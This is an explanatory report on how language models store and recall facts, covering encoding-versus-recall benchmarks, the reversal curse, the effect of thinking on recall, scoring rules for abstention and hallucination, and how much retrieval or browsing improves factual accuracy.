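One of the paper's examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a text mentions the band before the club, the answer to a direct question is the club and the answer to a reverse question is the band.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. In the first, the model receives the article up to just before the club's name, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a question, because assistants are better at answering questions than at continuing documents.

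Four more questions test recall without the article. Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. The other two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers don't count. If a model names the Boardwalk five times, names another club twice and abstains once, its grade is 5/7, or 0.71. A grade above 0.5 is a pass.

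A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests without thinking. It knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. These definitions give five profiles, and the table shows how often each occurred in four of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
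| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Suppose a model completes the Oasis article correctly but names the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk. The profile is recall with thinking if thinking corrects the answer, and recall failure if it doesn't. A model that cannot complete the article might still recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. If it infers the answer from those two facts, the profile is inference without encoding.

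Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with it. Of the facts each model never got right, about 75% were recall failures for GPT-5 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. In Google Research's August 2026 summary, the researchers conclude that further gains may come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models or more data.

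Increasing size alone, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, cut encoding failures in Google's Gemma 3 models from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. When asked an ordinary question, the larger model still could not recall many of the facts it had gained.

### Rare facts

Researchers have known for years that closed-book accuracy falls as subjects become more obscure. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular subjects. The usual explanation was that models had no room for rare facts or had not seen them often enough to store them.

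WikiProfile suggests a different explanation for recent large models, that they have encoded most of the facts they get wrong but fail to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of rare facts, taken from the least-visited fifth of the study's Wikipedia pages, and 99.5% of popular facts, taken from the most-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones.

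The older explanation may still have been right about older models. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B had a much larger gap than the leading models between the share of popular facts they encoded and the share of rare ones.

Page views are also a rough measure of rarity, because facts about a well-known subject can be obscure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about the years they were founded or opened. Models did 4 points better on names than on years for obscure subjects and 25.5 points better for prominent ones, probably because many texts name a famous bridge but few say when it opened.

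### Questions asked in reverse

In a paper presented in 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail when a question gives B and asks for A. This may be because models are trained to predict the next token. A sentence that begins with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk trains the model to predict the club from the band, but not the reverse.

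The reversal curse persists in newer models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on them. Google Research takes this as evidence that the models encode the association in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall.

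The multiple-choice result supports the second half of that claim better than the first. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which requires only the forward association. Either way, the fact is in the weights. Thinking may allow the same check, since a model can list likely bands before choosing one. Thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

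### Why thinking helps a model remember

Thinking can help a model recall facts that it could not work out by reasoning, such as the name of a club. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the paper reports both 5–15% and 5–20%, and GPT-5's profile shares imply about 17%. One would expect this difference if thinking mainly retrieves stored facts.

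With thinking, the models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently across the eight samples. This suggests that thinking did not help them simply by making the answers more varied, and so making it more likely that one of the eight was right. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to think step by step, became less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Thinking to Recall*. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. In one experiment, the team replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple templated questions. Using the sentence only once helped less. The model therefore benefits from the extra computation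 of each additional token, even when the text is meaningless. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

Recalling related facts helps too. With thinking turned off, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model its own list, without the statement that identified the tenth king. It answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such lists helped more than filler.

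The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every recalled fact was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. In a simulation that kept only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

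Training may also help models retrieve facts stored in their weights. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

### Hidden knowledge

Other researchers have looked for stored facts by examining what a model computes before it answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that answered "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington State but also gave a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first only 17.2% of the time but in its top five 57.9% of the time. Some of that increase must be chance, since five guesses are more likely than one to include the right city.

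*Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge more strictly. A model has it if some function of its internal state ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its observable output. In the three models tested, the internal method found more knowledge than any external method, by an average of 40% in relative terms.

Hidden knowledge helps a user only if it can be brought out, and the methods for doing so have drawbacks. In *MAPLE*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods on three families of models. They used 1,303 Wikipedia facts and confirmed that each is stated in a sentence in the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model. Prompts that made a model write down what it remembered before answering corrected the most errors, including some where the model had not found the answer in 20 attempts. They also turned some right answers into wrong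 ones.

### How far the WikiProfile result can be trusted

Google Research checked whether its findings depended on its methods. When it raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, which in practice requires every graded answer to be right, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures became relatively more important. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. The reversal results held when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

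These checks don't measure how much the definitions themselves contribute to the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would therefore encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though recall was no harder for it than completing the article. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about Oasis will probably pass the next, so the definitions explain less of the actual gap than this example suggests.

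Direct questions alone give a fairer comparison. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts on these questions, still several times the 5% of facts it had not encoded. Thinking raised recall by 12 points, from 82.9%, and left only about 5% of encoded facts unrecalled. With thinking, failures of recall on direct questions are therefore about as common as missing facts on this benchmark. The case for a recall bottleneck is strongest for reverse questions and for answers given without thinking.

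The long context in the encoding tests is another weakness. If the article has already mentioned Manchester, a model that never learned about the gig might still guess a well-known Manchester club. The researchers tried to prevent this by turning thinking off and having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that were easy to guess. One example in its instructions is "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ...", which is easy to complete with "South Africa". They did not separately measure how often a model could guess the remaining facts. The smallest Gemma model passed an encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the answers are not obvious from the context alone. But GPT-5 has far more background knowledge to guess from.

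### Facts outside Wikipedia

The main reason for doubt is that the facts tested come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor as training data. Google Research warns that the findings may not hold for other sources. A model may have encoded 95% of these facts and still lack most of what appears in local newspapers, company records or specialist journals.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, with multiple-choice questions based on web pages and academic papers from that data. Some questions are about subjects that appear in the data exactly once. For rare facts, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors scored 84%, while the model itself chose the right answer only 54% of the time. This suggests that even a single mention can leave some information about a fact in the weights.

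The 84% and 54% scores measure different things, so the difference between them is not the share of facts lost in recall. Multiple-choice questions also allow guessing. The largest OLMo 2 model picked the right answer about 44% of the time on questions about events after its release, even though the researchers had removed every question that any of their models could answer without seeing the options. An accuracy of 54% on rare facts therefore doesn't mean that the model could recall half of them unaided.

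*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives more support to the view that obscure facts are missing. It has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of related evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. On average, models recognized 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised overall accuracy by about 16 points. Among open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did no better than older ones of similar size. If those models had stored most of the answers, one might expect nearly three years of better training methods to have helped the newer ones recall more.

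Thinking helped less on these questions than on WikiProfile. It raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, partly because some models abstained more often when they could think. The benefit was greatest at medium difficulty and disappeared at the hardest level, as expected if those facts are missing from the weights. But on the second-hardest level, thinking raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 16.5% to 46.4%, so at least one large model has stored many obscure facts that it does not recall without thinking. The benchmark measures only answers, so it cannot show whether a larger model stores more facts or is better at recalling them.

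Developers can look for missing facts in their own training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a team that collected web pages that helped answer benchmark questions and found that more than 60% of them were absent from the final training set. The team had left out some of the sources at the start, and its filters had discarded other pages. A missing page does not prove that a fact is missing, since another page may state it. But when the team added the pages in training experiments, the model's factual scores improved.

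### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would use a model with public training data, so that researchers could count how often each fact appears. They would choose facts from many kinds of sources, including facts that appear once, ten, a hundred and a thousand times. They would give encoding and recall the same number of tests and the same pass mark. To measure guessing, they would also run the encoding test on articles about events after the model's training, where any correct completion must come from the context or general knowledge.

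If encoding stayed well above the guessing rate for facts stated only a few times, while recall fell, the WikiProfile result would extend to obscure facts, and improving recall would help more than making models larger. If encoding also fell to the guessing rate, the model would lack those facts, and thinking could not reliably recover them. OLMo 2 would be a good model to test first because two of the studies above have already searched its training data. But its largest version has only 32 billion parameters, and encoding improves with size, so a developer with a much larger model would have to repeat the test on that model's training data.

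## Whether models can tell what they do not know

A model with an incomplete memory can still be reliable if it can tell which questions it is able to answer and declines the rest. In closed-book use, this ability keeps the model from guessing. A model with a search tool also needs it to decide when to search.

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. It is the abbreviation of the Production Guild of Great Britain, but one model answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another named a closed-end fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context.

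### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays absent from its training data will score about 10 points and give about 3,640 false dates, while a model that always abstains will score zero.

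Kalai and colleagues prove this for any set of beliefs a model might have about which answer the grader will accept. Some answer must be acceptable, so at least one has a positive chance of earning the point. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favor hallucination, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains hallucinations.

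Accuracy scores influence which models and training methods developers choose. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%, although it answered 75% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%.

### When a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ points, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering then earns an average of

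$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. An examiner who wants answers only when the model is more than $t$ confident can set $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Giving $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same rule, because answering then has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining scores $t$.

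A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the SimpleQA ranking. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, then over 100 questions gpt-5-thinking-mini scores $22 - 26L$ and o4-mini scores $24 - 75L$. The more cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher when $L$ is greater than 2/49, or about 4% of the credit for a right answer.

Graders have usually applied such penalties without telling the model in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring in the prompt so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise abstain. No single penalty suits every question, since a made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less damage than a made-up weight limit for an elevator.

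Open rubrics can also show whether a model's low accuracy comes from abstaining or from poor recall. In a new run of the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6% when the prompt did not mention scoring. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the first prompt had come from abstaining.

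However, a good score on open-rubric questions doesn't show that a model can judge the stakes for itself. Models usually have to do so in practice because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions.

### Four frontier models and a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They used the full SimpleQA set and four models. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains.

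Comparing a model's answers to the same question can expose guesses because guesses tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Two random guesses at a birthday have a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing. But this check misses mistakes that a model repeats. If 90% of a model's answers contain the same misconception, two independent answers will both contain it 81% of the time.

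The table shows results for prompts that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
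| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions, so most of its remaining errors may have been ones it makes consistently. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

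The team then stated the scoring in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, and also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. With no penalty, abstaining has no benefit, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but it is weaker support for the proposal because the method was different.

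Stating the penalty also helped without the check. Under a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt included the penalty. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The four models did not abstain enough. Without the check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always responded "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one. The scoring at that penalty favored answering only above 75% confidence, so a model that estimated its chances of being right accurately and followed the rule would have been right on more than three-quarters of the questions it answered.

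These prompts removed the reward for guessing, and the models still guessed too often, so bad scoring during the test can't be the whole explanation for hallucination. Earlier training may have trained the models to guess, or they may have poorly estimated how likely they were to be right, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. But the improvement from the consistency check indicates that the models' answers contained usable evidence of uncertainty that the models did not act on.

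### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience tests recall and abstention. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the team tested them on models from many companies.

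One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models have no documents or tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

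A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the best strategy is to answer whenever confidence exceeds 50%. The prompt does not state this threshold. A model that treats "confident" as meaning 90% will score lower because it withholds answers that are 70% likely to be right, although many users would prefer its caution.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained, and therefore scored zero, would have placed fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

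### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured on AA-Omniscience, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures are compatible because the hallucination rate covers only the 32.8% of questions that the model did not get right. As a share of all questions, its wrong answers were

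$$0.726 \times 32.8\% = 23.8\%$$

Fable 5.1 gave a false answer to about one question in four. It abstained on 6.6% of questions and gave a partially correct answer to another 2.4%. About 72% of the answers it gave were right.

Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly. The newer model gave 1.8 percentage points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so its index did not change. The newer model was slightly less useful on these questions for a user who minds a false answer more than a missing one.

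A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. In the original tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It answered 26% of the other 84% wrongly, or about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

### The board in December 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers a revised question set launched in October 2026. The new set has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, then added new ones. It now calls the index the "net score" and warns against comparing scores directly across versions. These were the leading results in early December, with each model's reasoning setting in parentheses where the board gives one.

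| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Martindale's November report described Gemini 4 Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate on this board.

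The net score and hallucination rate imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so roughly 93% of its definite answers were right. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and about 22% wrongly. Its share of right answers was about 9 points higher than Carbon's, but its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

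This is rapid progress, given that the best score was 4.8 when the benchmark launched in November 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro soon raised it to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Both scores come from the original question set, before Artificial Analysis removed questions as too easy. Carbon's result also weakens the claim that models cannot tell what they do not know, at least for short questions with one definite answer and a prompt that invites them to abstain.

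### Signals inside the model

The consistency check estimates uncertainty from a model's answers. Researchers have also looked for uncertainty in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced factual recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examined how the model declines to answer. They found a group of internal features that favor refusal and are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress the refusal, so the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

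This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the particular fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a correct title. Such a signal works best on completely unknown subjects and worst on obscure facts about famous ones.

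*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening them could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Features found in the base models also affected refusals in the chat versions, so post-training may teach a model to act on a signal that pretraining has already produced.

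In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it gives a random invented item a higher risk score than a random genuine one 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

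A detector with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes when false items are rare. Suppose 5% of the names in a text are invented, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 15% of the genuine names. Of 1,000 names, it would flag 40 invented ones and about 143 genuine ones, so most warnings would be false alarms. A reader could still use the warnings to decide which names to check first.

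The confidence that models state in words has been a poorer guide. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, models give a confidence level with each answer. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on it. They also point out that calibration would not be enough, because a model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, yet a user who ignored the confidence figure would receive only false answers.

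Even a small model can sometimes recognize which questions it cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that has learned some must assess whether it has learned enough. Additional knowledge can therefore create more borderline cases, even as it reduces the number of questions a model cannot answer.

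### True answers withheld

Every rule for abstaining also withholds some right answers. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered correctly rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it answered wrongly rose by 55.9 points, from 20.8% to 76.7%. This suggests that only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right.

By abstaining, GPT-5-mini withheld about one correct answer for every ten false ones. Abstaining is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is probably true of most factual questions. But GPT-5-mini also withheld about a quarter of all the answers it could get right. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding about a fifth of the answers it could get right.

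The consistency check sacrificed more right answers. In the runs without stated scoring, it removed 19 points of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers but also 10 points of its right ones, or roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones. The check is worthwhile for that model only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. It also requires a second answer and a comparison for every question.

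These losses probably fall most heavily on facts that a model stores but recalls only some of the time. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, both answers will be right only 36% of the time. The check will therefore discard 40% of the model's correct answers to that question.

Abstaining costs less when the model can do something other than decline. If it can search instead, and a search earns an average of $v$ points after its mistakes and delay, the model should answer from memory only when

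$$p > \frac{L + v}{1 + L}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a search is worth 0.5 points, the confidence a model needs before answering from memory rises from 50% to 75%. A model that is 60% sure should then search, though it should answer if it has no search tool.

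## How much retrieval adds, and for which questions

Retrieval helps a lot when the model's weights lack the answer, but it adds nothing when the model would have been right anyway. To measure the benefit, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with and without retrieval. The most systematic comparison uses small models because training them many times takes relatively little compute.

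### A controlled study of training and retrieval

Singh and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on web pages from the public DCLM collection. They varied the amount of training text, up to 100 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 75 billion for the largest. They also built retrieval indexes of up to 20 billion tokens. Each smaller index was a subset of the larger ones, so only the size changed. Some indexes held only pages outside the model's training text, and others held only pages from it.

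The researchers used nine tests, including SimpleQA and Natural Questions. Models this small rarely answer such questions correctly, so the main measure was the perplexity of the right answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every character, and 2 means that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely characters. Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

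$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + L_0 \;-\; C\,N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D/N}{10}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)$$

Here $L$ is the perplexity, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the index, with $N$, $D$ and $R$ in billions. The first three terms describe the model without retrieval. $A N^{-\alpha}$ shrinks as the model grows, $B D^{-\beta}$ shrinks as the training set grows, and $L_0$ is the perplexity that would remain however large both became.

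The last term is the reduction due to retrieval. $C$ sets its overall size for a given test. If $\delta$ is positive, larger models gain less, and if $\zeta$ is positive, models with more training text per parameter gain less. Because of the logarithm, each addition to the index helps less than the one before, and $\eta$ sets the smallest index that still helps.

On SimpleQA, the exponents $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.814 and 0.388. With the same index and the same amount of training text per parameter, retrieval lowers perplexity about 42 times as much for the smallest model as for the largest. Ten times as much training text per parameter cuts the gain to 41% of what it was. Both exponents are positive on seven of the nine tests. The exceptions are CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning.

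The formula's average error on results left out of the fit was 6.3%. A simpler version, in which every model gained equally from a given index, had an error of 7.0%. This difference is some evidence, though not overwhelming, that the gain depends on the model.

### Why a small index brought most of the gain

Across the tests, an index with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. For the 1-billion-parameter model, that index has 1 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number in the largest index used with that model.

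A small index is unlikely to hold most of the facts that people need, because a random sample of a billion tokens from the web will seldom include the page that answers a particular SimpleQA question. If retrieval had helped mainly by finding such pages, the gain should have kept growing as the index covered more of the web. Singh and colleagues read the retrieved passages and found that they often had the right topic but lacked the name or date in question. A passage about medieval court records makes the vocabulary of a legal-history answer more likely even if it doesn't contain the answer, and a small index is enough to supply passages like that.

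For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving only from text they had been trained on gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was greatest for models with little training and nearly disappeared for those with a lot.

Failures of recall may explain part of this, but a model also doesn't store everything it sees in training. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the 728-million-parameter model could hold about 1.5 billion bits. It read up to 72.8 billion tokens, and at that maximum it had room for only 0.02 bits per token, so its weights cannot have kept most details of the text. Either way, developers have good reason to keep a document in the index after training on it.

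Singh and colleagues also calculated how much additional training would have lowered perplexity as much as the index did. On Natural Questions, a token in the index was equivalent to 0.23 training tokens for models that had seen about one token per parameter, 2.7 for those that had seen ten, and 13.6 for those that had seen a hundred. The last figure is high largely because further training has so little effect on those models. The comparison leaves out computation. Converting the index into embeddings took almost 12 times as much computation as training the smallest model, but only a quarter as much as training the largest.

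### Likelihood and accuracy point in opposite directions

On five of the six multiple-choice tests that Singh and colleagues analyzed, larger models gained less from retrieval in perplexity but more in accuracy. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is more probable than the others. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 4%, and for a wrong one from 2% to 6%. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model might go from 30% to 36% on the right answer and from 34% to 30% on the wrong one, which is a much smaller relative change but enough to correct its choice.

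On the sixth test, CommonsenseQA, larger models gained more by both measures. Accuracy is the measure that matters more to users, but the six tests cover science and common sense, where a model has to apply a passage. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the share of exactly right answers hardly changed, so the study doesn't show whether larger models also gain more accuracy on obscure facts.

The formula can't predict what happens in frontier systems either. Grok 4, at three trillion parameters, is a thousand times as large as the largest model in the study. Extending the formula that far would divide the SimpleQA gain by a further 280, reducing it to almost nothing. But Haas and colleagues found with SimpleQA Verified that frontier models get many questions of this kind wrong from memory and almost none wrong when they can search. The small models in the study received five passages from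 a single search of a random sample of the web and had no training in how to use them, whereas a current assistant can search the whole web, open a page and try again. The study's more general finding, that the benefit depends on the model, the question and the measure, probably still applies to frontier systems.

### The same model with and without browsing

For large models, the clearest comparison of answers with and without browsing dates from the release of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI charted the "hallucination rate", the share of all claims in long answers that were false, with browsing off, and published a second chart for five of the same models with browsing on. The questions came from LongFact, which asks about general concepts or particular objects, such as people, places and events, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies.

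| Model | LongFact concepts, off → on | LongFact objects, off → on | FActScore, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

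Browsing cut the share of false claims in biographies by 73–86%. Biographies are full of dates, places and job titles, which a model can easily get wrong from memory. On general concepts, the effect ranged from a cut of about a third to an increase of about a third. The increase, for o4-mini, was less than one percentage point and could be due to chance.

A better model can matter as much as a search tool. In biographies, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false without browsing, compared with 5.7% of o3's claims with browsing. Because these percentages cover only the claims each model made, a model could also lower its percentage by writing shorter or vaguer answers.

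Ordinary use is harder than these benchmarks. In real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, more than four times its error rate on biographies. Many of those conversations probably involved questions that can't be answered from a single web page.

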